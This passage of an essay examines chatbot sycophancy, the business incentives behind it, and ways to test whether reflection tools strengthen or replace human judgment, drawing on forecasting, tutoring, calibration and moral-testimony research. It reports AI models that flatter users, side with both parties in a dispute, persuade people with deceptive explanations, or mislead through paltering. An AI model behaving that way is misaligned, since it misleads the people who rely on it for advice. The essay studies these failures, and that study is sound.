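Low sycophancy scores can also mean that a test has become too easy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models almost never failed older tests. The researchers then switched to testing whether a model accepts the user's framing of a quarrel in which the user was at fault. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, accepted it in half the cases. That rate is imprecise because they used only ten prompts, but the difference between the tests matters because a model can avoid praising Ruth and still accept her story that her brother doesn't care.

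A better test would give the same model both sides. Ruth could describe the argument with her brother in one conversation, and he could describe it in another. If the chatbot tells each of them that the other is being unreasonable, at least one of those answers is wrong, and we can see that without knowing the right answer. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats favouring both opponents as the clearest sign that a model is too accommodating. Sycophancy also varies with how people access a model, as the paper's title states. Researchers often use a programming interface, so their results may not hold for the app on Ruth's phone.

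### Reasons for companies to do better

OpenAI and Anthropic have made public promises about their users' long-term interests. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it didn't judge ChatGPT by how much time people spent on it, and that if someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think the question through instead of giving an answer. Anthropic wants Claude to resemble a knowledgeable friend who speaks frankly, and to avoid encouraging excessive use. Critics can quote such promises when a company breaks them. But neither company has published a measure of whether users are better off a year later, and Anthropic says that what good guidance is and how to measure it are still open questions. It proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance.

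The companies have also shown that they can offer a Socratic assistant when they want to. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each introduced a learning or study mode, which responds to a student's question with hints and further questions. These modes need little more than a different set of instructions, so a similar mode for personal decisions would be easy to build. Homework is an easier case, though, because it usually has a correct answer for the questions to lead to. And a student who gets tired of hints can switch back to the ordinary chatbot.

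Universities that buy chatbots for their students are a more promising source of demand for chatbots that question their users. A university wants its students to learn to write, even when a student would rather be handed a finished essay. Institutions could therefore pay for questioning that individuals wouldn't choose for themselves. This depends on the institution having the right aims, and an employer may not have them.

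Competition for users' trust may not make chatbots less sycophantic. It should in principle, because a chatbot that agrees with everything is useless as an adviser, and the complaints about GPT-4o show that users object when they notice sycophancy. But Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic models more, so a company could win trust by flattering people well. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes a similar pattern in an Anthropic study, where users at first gave positive ratings to conversations that undermined their own decision-making.

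Advertising has worsened the incentives for part of the market. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that adverts would be clearly separate from answers, would not influence them, and would not appear beside sensitive subjects such as mental health. Anthropic responded by announcing that Claude would stay free of advertising, arguing that even separate adverts give a company a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot.

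Anthropic was promoting its own product, but the argument is sound. A company that earns money from each advert it shows gains when Ruth sends 40 messages about her brother instead of four. A subscription company earns the same either way, though it needs her to renew next month. OpenAI's promises address the obvious danger, such as a care home paying to be recommended. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a gradual drift towards answers that prolong the conversation, because the model changes for many other reasons at the same time.

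### The adoption gap

One response to chatbots that are too agreeable is to build something better, but Forethought expects this to be hard even if the product is good, partly because many people won't care enough to look for it. On the evening after her father's fall, Ruth doesn't look for a tool that will question her, because she wants somebody to tell her what to do. She also can't know whether the questioning will help until she has tried it. People do pay therapists and coaches to question them, but usually after months of being unhappy.

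People also have to trust a reflection tool more than most software, because it works best when they tell it about private matters such as their marriages and debts. A new tool has no track record, whereas people come to trust a general chatbot by asking it everyday questions about things like cooking before they ask about their parents.

A specialised tool has to be clearly better than a free chatbot that users already have open. Forethought suggests several possible advantages, such as a more suitable interface, training on the methods of professional coaches, and measuring success by what users think after careful reflection. But most of these tools will run on the same models as the chatbots, so each new model that improves them will improve the free chatbot too. The chatbot company can also copy any feature that proves popular. Forethought would count that as a success, because far more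 people would benefit. It also accepts that specialised tools may turn out to be no better than chatbots, in which case reformers should focus on influencing the companies that make the chatbots.

### Ways to close the gap

One proposal is to start with a niche where people badly need a better tool. *Ansari* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about Islam that looks up religious texts before answering, something some of the Muslims on Reddit found lacking in ChatGPT. By March 2026 it had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages, and about 84 percent of user ratings were positive. Its users wanted practical rulings as well as explanations, and a few came to it in grief or crisis. This is a success for a specialised tool, although it averages about 290 conversations a day and user ratings have the weakness already described.

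Forethought would start with high-stakes businesses, where the results are easier to measure. A trading firm can count its expensive mistakes before and after it adopts a tool, so the delayed benefit of being challenged would eventually show up in its accounts. But a tool built for this market will get good at preventing losses, and may not get much better at helping people with personal decisions, such as whether to keep a promise to a parent.

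People don't have to install anything or form a new habit if the tool is built into software they already use. A briefing tool could work inside Slack or an email program, and Ansari increasingly reaches people through other companies' assistants. But the tool then depends on the host company, which can change its terms or offer its own version.

Non-profit builders would have no advertisers or shareholders to please, and Forethought argues that the pressure to please them influences a tool through thousands of small design decisions. But non-profits have to pay for computing power and engineers every month, and the grants that funded most of the existing prototypes ran for weeks or months. Forethought therefore advises non-profits to publish evaluations of other people's tools instead of building their own.

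Public testing seems the most promising of these remedies for now. It costs much less than building a rival to ChatGPT, and it could improve the chatbots that people already use. Evaluators could run the two-sided test on every major chatbot each month, through its public app, and publish the results by name. Companies already boast about their scores in mathematics and coding, and they might compete on this test too if the evaluators keep changing the disputes so that nobody can train a model on them.

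### From Ought to Elicit

Ought was a non-profit research group founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, who later judged the essay competition on automating wisdom. It began with a problem close to Ruth's, how people could get trustworthy help from AI on open-ended questions when they couldn't easily check the answer. Its main idea was to split a hard question into pieces small enough for someone to judge each one in a few minutes without knowing the rest.

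Ought tested this with people before relying on machines. In an experiment published in 2020, participants evaluated short arguments about film reviews, each seeing only one step. Together they caught some of the bad arguments, but they disagreed so often about individual steps that Ought considered the method fragile, even for arguments of five steps or fewer. Arguments about what a daughter owes her father would presumably produce more disagreement than arguments about what a review said.

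Ought then built Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and extracts their methods and results into a table. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. It raised $9 million from investors that year and now sells subscriptions.

Elicit overcame each part of the adoption gap. Researchers already wanted to finish literature reviews sooner, so it didn't have to create demand. They could check its claims against the papers, which gave them a reason to trust it. For a while it also had a clear advantage over general chatbots, which were notorious for inventing references. Chatbots with web search have since become much stronger competitors.

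Elicit kept Ought's idea of dividing work into steps that people can check, but applied it to different questions. It succeeded with questions whose answers are in published papers, where users can tell a good answer from a bad one. Ruth could use it to find trials of ways to prevent falls, but it wouldn't help her decide how much weight to give her promise. A non-profit that needs paying customers will probably face the same pressure to build informing tools.

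## How to tell whether a tool improves judgment

Elicit's users can check its answers against published papers, but nobody can look up whether a person decided well, so builders of reflection tools need other measures. The table lists eight, from the most objective, which is scored against actual events, to the least objective, which depends on the user's mood.

| Yardstick | What it captures | How a tool could score well without helping |
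|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions that resolve | Whether beliefs match what later happens | It supplies the answer and the user copies it |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches how often a person is right | It makes the user hedge about everything |
| Spotting bad arguments | Whether a person notices that a conclusion doesn't follow | It makes her suspicious of sound arguments too |
| Stating an opponent's case fairly | Whether she understands the view she rejects | It gives her a script to recite |
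| Consistency across cases | Whether she treats similar cases alike | It gives her one crude rule for everything |
| Stability over time | Whether a view outlasts the mood she formed it in | It makes her stubborn |
| Endorsement later | Whether she approves of a choice after time to think | It keeps reassuring her that she chose well |
| Satisfaction now | Whether she liked the conversation | It flatters her |

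### Questions that resolve

Some of the beliefs behind Ruth's decision will turn out true or false. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her father will fall again by June. Forecasters grade such estimates with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Ruth scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if he falls and 0.7² = 0.49 if he doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25. Because the gap is squared, Ruth gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 70 percent and says so, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she said she was certain he would fall, she could expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

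You can tell almost nothing about a person's judgment from one forecast, so researchers average the scores of many. They compare only people who answered the same questions, because anyone can get close to a perfect score of zero on an easy one, such as whether there will be an earthquake somewhere next month. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites 2024 results in which the general public averaged 0.121 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, averaged 0.096.

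Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether a chatbot makes people's forecasts more accurate. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to predict six numbers more than five weeks ahead, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Because the answers were amounts, the main score was the distance from the true number instead of the Brier score, which is for probabilities.

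The good assistant reduced people's errors by 24 percent compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one reduced them by 28 percent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, even though the good assistant, when asked directly, overestimated the number of arrivals by 20 percent and the poor one by 471 percent.

One question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network distorted the comparison. Some people may have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the poor assistant's enormous numbers happened to bring its users closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the poor one by 29 percent. This result is more believable, but Schoenegger and colleagues chose to drop the question after seeing the data.

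Even then, the poor assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation may be that many people have no idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day, so even a number that is wrong by half is much better than a wild guess. A builder who compared only the poor assistant with the control group would have called it a success. The experiment also had no group without AI, and nobody had to make forecasts without the assistant afterwards, so we can't tell whether anyone became a better forecaster.

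Newer work puts more weight on the person using the tool. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams working without AI to 14 teams that could use one of four language models. It sorted the AI users into those who adopted the model's answer, those who used it to check a guess of their own, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. Participants came to these styles on their own, so if one style did better, this may be because more capable people preferred it.

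### Confidence that matches accuracy

A calibrated person is right about 70 percent of the time when she says she is 70 percent sure. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tried to teach calibration to 300 novices, who judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94 percent of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were usually close to 0 or 100 percent, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. Then everyone judged new cells without the AI.

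Only the people who had seen the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The Brier score shows what they gained, because an average score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination measures how well someone's probabilities separate the cancerous cells from the others. Uncertainty depends only on how common cancer is, and equals 0.25 here because half the cells were cancerous. Before seeing the AI, this group had a calibration error of 0.063 and discrimination of 0.058, for a score of about 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 its members would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Afterwards, calibration error was 0.041 and discrimination 0.068, for a score of about 0.223. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from calibration. The rest came from discrimination, but the group's gain in discrimination wasn't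 reliably larger than the other groups' gains.

These people had mostly learned to be less sure of themselves. That helps anyone who is overconfident, but a tool that taught Ruth to say "probably" more often would score just as well without helping her tell a dangerous staircase from a safe one. The experiment also shows that developers can't judge a teaching tool by the quality of its own answers, since the display that described the AI least accurately taught people the most.

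### Spotting bad arguments

Logic provides a fairly firm test even on moral subjects, because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that it doesn't follow from the premises. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation, and some got the same information as a question. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* describes one example, a claim that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing. The AI's question was whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

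In one experiment, people who got questions from an AI were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help. This is some of the best evidence for questioning tools, because the statements could be checked against logic. But the AI was always right, so its questions pointed to real flaws. A tool that questions everything someone says will sometimes make them doubt a good argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a more realistic test, with logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and an AI that was right only 60 percent of the time. This made it possible to measure how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones.

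Spotting faulty logic can help people resist deception by AI. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which an AI's deceptive explanations of news headlines were more persuasive than honest ones, but less so when their logic was faulty. Checking the logic doesn't catch false premises, though. If a chatbot tells Ruth that everyone who enters a care home declines within a year, and so her father would too, the argument is valid but its premise is false.

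### Softer yardsticks

Li and colleagues asked the AI Reflector's users how well they understood their opponents' reasons, and scored the quality of the discussion that followed. A more direct test of understanding would have Ruth write her brother's case for the care home. People who agree with her brother would then read it alongside statements by real supporters of care homes and try to pick out hers. If they can't, she knows what his side thinks, though she may still give it no weight.

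Researchers can test consistency by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. They could ask half the participants about a daughter's promise to her father and the other half about a son's promise to his mother. They could also swap the order of two cases, which has changed even professional philosophers' judgments. But it is hard to decide which details shouldn't matter. Someone could consistently think, for example, that a promise made at a funeral binds more strongly than one made at breakfast.

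The stability of a person's moral views is easy to measure by asking the same question again later, but it doesn't by itself show good judgment. Someone can keep a view without having thought it through, and a careful reasoner may change hers for a good reason, such as her father having a stroke.

Whether people later endorse their decisions is more informative when researchers assign tools at random. Whether Ruth regrets her decision will depend partly on luck, such as whether the care home changes hands. Across several hundred people, luck should be about equal in each group, so a clear difference in regret would come from the tool. But the tool may have reduced regret only by consoling people, without improving their judgment.

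User satisfaction is the easiest measure for companies to collect, but it is a poor guide to whether a tool improves judgment. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that most people trusted and preferred one style of explanation over another, but warned against treating such ratings as evidence of better decisions. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research gave higher ratings to chatbots that flattered them.

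### With the tool and without it

To find out whether a tool strengthens people's judgment or substitutes for it, researchers need to test people twice, once with the tool and again after taking it away. The first test measures what the person and the tool can do together, and the second measures what the person has learned. Both tests need a comparison group that never had the tool, since people also improve with practice.

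*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) used this design with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

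| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. Anyone who had measured only practice scores would have wrongly concluded that it helped students learn. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time. But the most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues think that students' reliance on it was a bigger problem than its mistakes.

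The tutor more than doubled practice scores and removed nearly all the harm, but its students did no better in the exam than students with books. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against treating this result as a gain in learning. Students with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had.

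A tool can improve people's skills as well as avoid harming them. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), an AI predicted a person's likely answer and explained how its own reasoning differed. People who got these explanations improved their decision-making skills more than people who got ordinary ones. A reflection tool could try this by telling Ruth that most people in her position think first of the danger of falls, and explaining why it began with what her father wants.

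All these tests came soon after the teaching, but Ruth's next hard decision may be three years away. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, acknowledges that measuring longer-term effects would require a different approach.

### How many people a study needs

A small study can easily miss a real effect, and it can also exaggerate one. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, which means that if the effect is as large as they expect, four out of five such studies would detect it. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is:

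n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. An effect of 0.3 needs roughly 175 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 needs roughly 1,600.

Suppose a reflection tool has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a researcher tests it with 20 people in each group. A difference would have to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to count as significant. The study will probably find no significant difference, but if it finds a benefit, it will overstate that benefit at least threefold. Journals and funders are more likely to hear about the studies that found an effect.

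An estimated effect can shrink from one experiment to the next, as it did in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). People practised fractions with or without GPT-5 and then had three problems to solve alone. In the first experiment, with 305 people, those who had used the AI did worse by 0.45 standard deviations. In the second, with 585 people, the gap was 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

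The second experiment also changed the rule for excluding people. In the first, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. The AI could help weak students solve that many, so more weak students remained in the AI group. In the second, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had the AI. A trial of a reflection tool could repeat the first experiment's mistake by excluding people who gave thoughtless answers while using the tool.

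When people work together, the effective sample size is closer to the number of groups than to the number of people. The forecasting study with 26 teams could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.1 standard deviations. Li and colleagues had about 130 groups in each condition and reported over 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.3. Under the simple formula, 80 percent power would require about 178 groups per condition, and 130 would give only about a two-in-three chance of detecting that effect. Their statistical controls may explain some of the difference.

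*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of learning experiments, puts the harm from the plain chatbot in Turkey at 0.19 standard deviations, so even small effects can be worth knowing about. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would also matter if a billion people used the tool. Detecting an effect that small takes 3,200 participants, which few academics can afford, but a company with a popular chatbot could recruit that many in an afternoon.

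### A trial for questions of value

A good trial could recruit people who are deciding about an elderly parent's care and randomly assign them to four groups. For a month, one group would use a questioning tool, one would use an ordinary chatbot, one would use a worksheet with the tool's questions, and one would get nothing. Comparing the tool and worksheet groups would show how much the software adds to the questions.

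Three months later, everyone would consider an unfamiliar problem without AI, such as whether a couple should stop paying their adult son's rent. They would pick out the bad arguments from a list. They would also write the best case for the choice they rejected, and supporters of that choice would grade it. They would also answer two versions of a case that differ only in a detail most people consider irrelevant.

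Participants could make forecasts about their own decisions that researchers would later check. At the start, each person could estimate the chance that her parent will be in hospital within six months, that she will still be visiting every week, and that her brother will still be speaking to her. The researchers would score these estimates with the Brier formula. After a year, an interviewer who didn't know which group she had been in would ask whether she stood by her decision. The interviewer would also ask her parent and brother how it had turned out for them, since a tool can leave its user content with a decision that made someone else worse off.

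To detect an effect of 0.3, the trial would need about 178 people per group at the end. If 30 percent dropped out, it would have to start with about 254 per group, or just over 1,000 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require nearly 2,300 people in total. The researchers should follow up everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the tool after two days. Otherwise, the results would exclude people who disliked the tool and make it look better than it is.

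Evaluators should announce before the test which result would count as success, and report each score separately. Combining the scores would require them to decide how much weight to give consistency relative to fairness to opponents, which is itself a value judgment.

### Testing the model instead of the person

By the time the results of such a trial came out, the company would probably have replaced the model. But evaluators can test a new model within days if they examine its answers instead of its users. Forethought calls such tests "epistemic virtue evals" and wants them to show people which AI systems most reliably avoid bias, sycophancy and manipulation.

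Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought has a more detailed list of what independent evaluators could publish. They could report what share of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and whether it contradicts itself with different audiences. They could use lie-detection methods on the model. They could also ask it pairs of similar questions, where its developer has a stake in only one, and check whether it becomes vaguer, changes its tone or relies on different sources. For example, they might ask about the drawbacks of two similar care homes, one of which advertises with the developer.

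A model could do well on most of these tests by saying very little. If it answers every hard question with "it depends on your values", it will make no false statements and contradict nobody, but it won't help Ruth. The tests also can't measure how using the model affects the person, as the experiment with the blood cells showed.

The one test with people on Finnveden's list checks whether they answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking to the AI about related matters. If they do systematically worse, the AI may be misleading them, perhaps by paltering (misleading with true statements), which can't be caught by checking each statement separately. This is the most useful test on the list for reflection tools, but it needs questions with known answers.

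### When experts disagree

Experts can still help rule out some verdicts. If nearly every ethicist on a panel rejects a verdict that ignores what Ruth's father wants, researchers can count how often a tool's users reach such verdicts. They can also check whether users know what the experts disagree about.

But suppose the panel splits 60 to 40 on whether Ruth may break her promise. If researchers scored users by their agreement with the majority, they would reward a tool for hiding the minority's reasons. If they scored only the quality of the reasoning, two people could get full marks and reach opposite conclusions. If the question has a true answer, at least one of them would be wrong, and researchers couldn't tell which from the scores.

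Good scores for reasoning are evidence of good conclusions about moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise or what we owe our parents, only if the habits that help people with forecasts and logic also help with those questions. Checking facts seems more likely to help with both than preferring simple principles does.

A tool could therefore pass every test in the trial and still favor one choice. If 60 percent of its users chose a care home, compared with 45 percent of the people who got no help, the researchers would know that the tool had changed what people decided, and they could read the conversations to see how. They still couldn't tell whether it had led people to better or worse decisions.

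## Whether the tools strengthen or replace a person's judgment

A tool could lead people to good decisions about their parents and still leave them less able to make the next decision, or unable to explain the one they made. Discussions of whether tools strengthen or replace judgment conflate three questions: whether the person keeps the skill without the tool, whose reasons determined the decision, and whether the person could have rejected the tool's advice.

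### Owen and the wrong labels

In this invented case, Owen runs a small bakery where Pat has worked for nineteen years. Twice this month she has put the wrong allergen label on a cake. Owen thinks he must either sack her or go on trusting her, and he can't bear to do either. A chatbot tells him to move Pat to the shop counter, because she has earned a job at the bakery through nineteen years of work, but not the right to keep her current role. Owen had never separated keeping her on from keeping her in that role. He tests the idea on the case of a delivery driver with failing eyesight, finds it works too, and moves Pat the next morning. He ignores the chatbot's other suggestion, a formal written warning, because he thinks it would humiliate her.

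Owen acted on reasons that he understands and could explain to Pat, although the chatbot thought of them first. He could have rejected the advice, and he did reject part of it. But his skill may not have changed. If he faces another dilemma next spring without the chatbot, he may again see only two options and get stuck.

Suppose he had instead spent a month with a tool that kept prompting him to consider what else he could do. He would probably get better at spotting a false choice, and he would put every reason in his own words. But if the prompts were only about where else Pat could be useful, he might never think of keeping her in the kitchen and having a colleague check the labels. The prompts would have excluded that option without presenting a view he could reject.

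Or suppose Owen was exhausted and followed the chatbot's advice without reading its reasons, even though he knew he could ignore it. He would have nothing to tell Pat when she asked why she had lost her place in the kitchen.

### Skill that needs practice

Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) starts from the deskilling of craft workers, whose abilities machines made unnecessary. Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argues that acting well also takes skill, because a person with good intentions may still not know what matters in a situation or how to respond. People learn this skill through practice, as Aristotle thought, so a technology that takes over the practice can weaken the skill in adults and keep young people from acquiring it. Her examples include robots that fight wars and robots that look after frail people. She also thinks technology could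 build moral skill if people design and use it for that purpose.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much people learn from the practice they would lose. A potter can see that her pot cracked in the kiln, but Owen may never find out whether he was right about Pat. If people learn little from practice without feedback, they lose less by giving it up than Vallor fears. They would still lose practice at things that do give them feedback, such as telling someone bad news in person.

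*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites Bainbridge's older point that automating routine work leaves the exceptions to people who no longer get routine practice. Someone who let a chatbot write her apologies to neighbours and her excuses for missing weddings, but kept the serious decisions for herself, would come to those decisions out of practice. Forethought, which supports these tools, lists among the risks of its own programme "epistemic dependency", in which people who rely on AI gradually lose their ability to reason critically.

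Losing a skill isn't always a harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They think losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values. That seems right, but moral judgment is almost by definition such a skill, so losing the skills that reflection tools help with would usually be disempowering.

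### Taking a moral view on trust

The philosopher Alison Hills is more concerned with whose reasons a decision is based on. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises a moral question. Eleanor asks a friend whose judgment is usually reliable, and the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her without thinking further.

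Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. Such understanding includes being able to follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, give that explanation in one's own words, and work out the answer in similar cases. If somebody offers Eleanor a leather coat, she will have to ring her friend again. Hills also thinks we should do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor can't, because she doesn't know what those reasons are.

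Paulina Sliwa replies in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people ask each other for moral advice all the time, and that following it can be the right thing to do. A woman in a quarrel may know that she isn't judging fairly. If she asks a fair-minded friend and follows his advice, she shows that she cares about acting well. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's case seems odd for other reasons, such as the difficulty of knowing whom to trust on a question that divides thoughtful people.

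Sliwa and Hills seem to disagree less than it first appears. Sliwa makes a good case that deferring can be right, and Hills makes a good case that the person who defers still lacks something afterwards. Ruth could accept a friend's verdict on the evening after her father's fall, then spend the following week working out whether she agrees.

Both arguments are weaker when the adviser is a chatbot. Unlike a busy friend, a chatbot will explain itself for as long as Eleanor likes, which partly answers Hills's complaint. But she still has to read the explanation and think about it, and in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, advice influenced people just as much when it came without an argument. Sliwa's defence requires some reason to think the adviser judges better. Ruth may have seen how her friend's advice turned out over twenty years, but she has no such record for a chatbot, and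 the company may replace the model next month. A popular chatbot that is wrong about promises may also repeat the mistake with everyone who asks, whereas a friend would mislead only a few people.

Sharma and colleagues lean towards Hills's view. They hold that each person has to discover her own values, so an AI that replaces her value judgments with its own may disempower her, even if its makers meant well. They also describe a danger that no single user could notice. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, and the work they produce with AI reflects its values more than theirs, the economy and culture could drift away from what people care about without anyone making an unreasonable choice. This builds on an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society.

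There are also recent arguments for deferring. Johnson and colleagues point out that deference can be wise, and David Wallace argues for judging AI research tools by their results. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that deference is not a problem in itself, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose to give up authority. Without that concession, the claim that everyone must discover her own values would count against much of ordinary religious life. For example, a Catholic who accepts her Church's teaching on divorce without working it out for herself hasn't obviously lost anything she values.

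### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often people hand their judgment to a chatbot. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations held on Claude's consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as technical help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three risks: that the user might end up with false beliefs, hand moral judgments over to the AI, or hand over actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

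Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own account of the study:

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgments handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depended heavily on the topic. According to the paper, about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture. The chart in Anthropic's account shows slightly higher figures, including 9.5 percent for relationships. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the rate was below 1 percent. The average across all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate in conversations where people use Claude for reflection.

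These figures measure the risk of harm, not harm itself. On the scale for moral judgments, a conversation scores "none" if Claude helps the user clarify her own values, and "moderate" if she regularly asks Claude what is right. If Owen often asked for verdicts, his conversations could score "moderate" even if he understood and tested every reason Claude gave. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

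Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. In about 1 in 5,600, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. "It wasn't me," some wrote afterwards. The researchers found no such signs for moral judgments, but they could detect them only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed regret. They would miss a user who absorbed a chatbot's view of her husband and never noticed that she had anything to regret.

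In a separate sample of rated conversations from the Anthropic study, those with a moderate or severe risk of undermining the user's decision-making got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on value judgments that weren't theirs. This drop is partly built into the method, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

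Anthropic stresses that Claude didn't usually push anyone. People asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and mostly accepted the answer. They apparently could have rejected it, but being able to reject answers protects people very little if they hardly ever do it. The transcripts can't show whether people accepted an answer because they had checked it or because they were tired.

More recent research on AI use in general is more encouraging, and suggests that people can hand over important work while still exercising their own judgment. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A team at Stanford found that in over half of the conversations they studied, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters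 of conversations, and they usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it unchanged. When Claude misunderstood a request, correcting it often made people clarify what they wanted.

An AI's answers may be harder to check on moral questions. In Anthropic's research on its own staff, engineers tended to delegate tasks whose results they could easily check, and most employees said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Someone advised to break a promise can't run a test to see whether the advice is right.

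### What workers say about their own thinking

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs who used AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made various kinds of thinking easier or harder. They also rated their confidence that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate its output.

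Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59 percent. They were less likely to report it when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely when they were confident in themselves or in their ability to evaluate the output. Akgun and Toker (2026) point out in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that general trust in AI didn't significantly predict it. How much a person trusts AI with the particular task does seem to matter.

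Most participants felt that AI had reduced the effort of thinking, but they also described new work, such as checking facts against other sources and fitting the output to their needs. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) takes this as evidence that AI redistributes critical thinking instead of removing it. This shift may be good enough for office work, but in a moral decision the work people hand over includes noticing what is at stake. Someone who only checks the finished advice will have trouble noticing what it left out.

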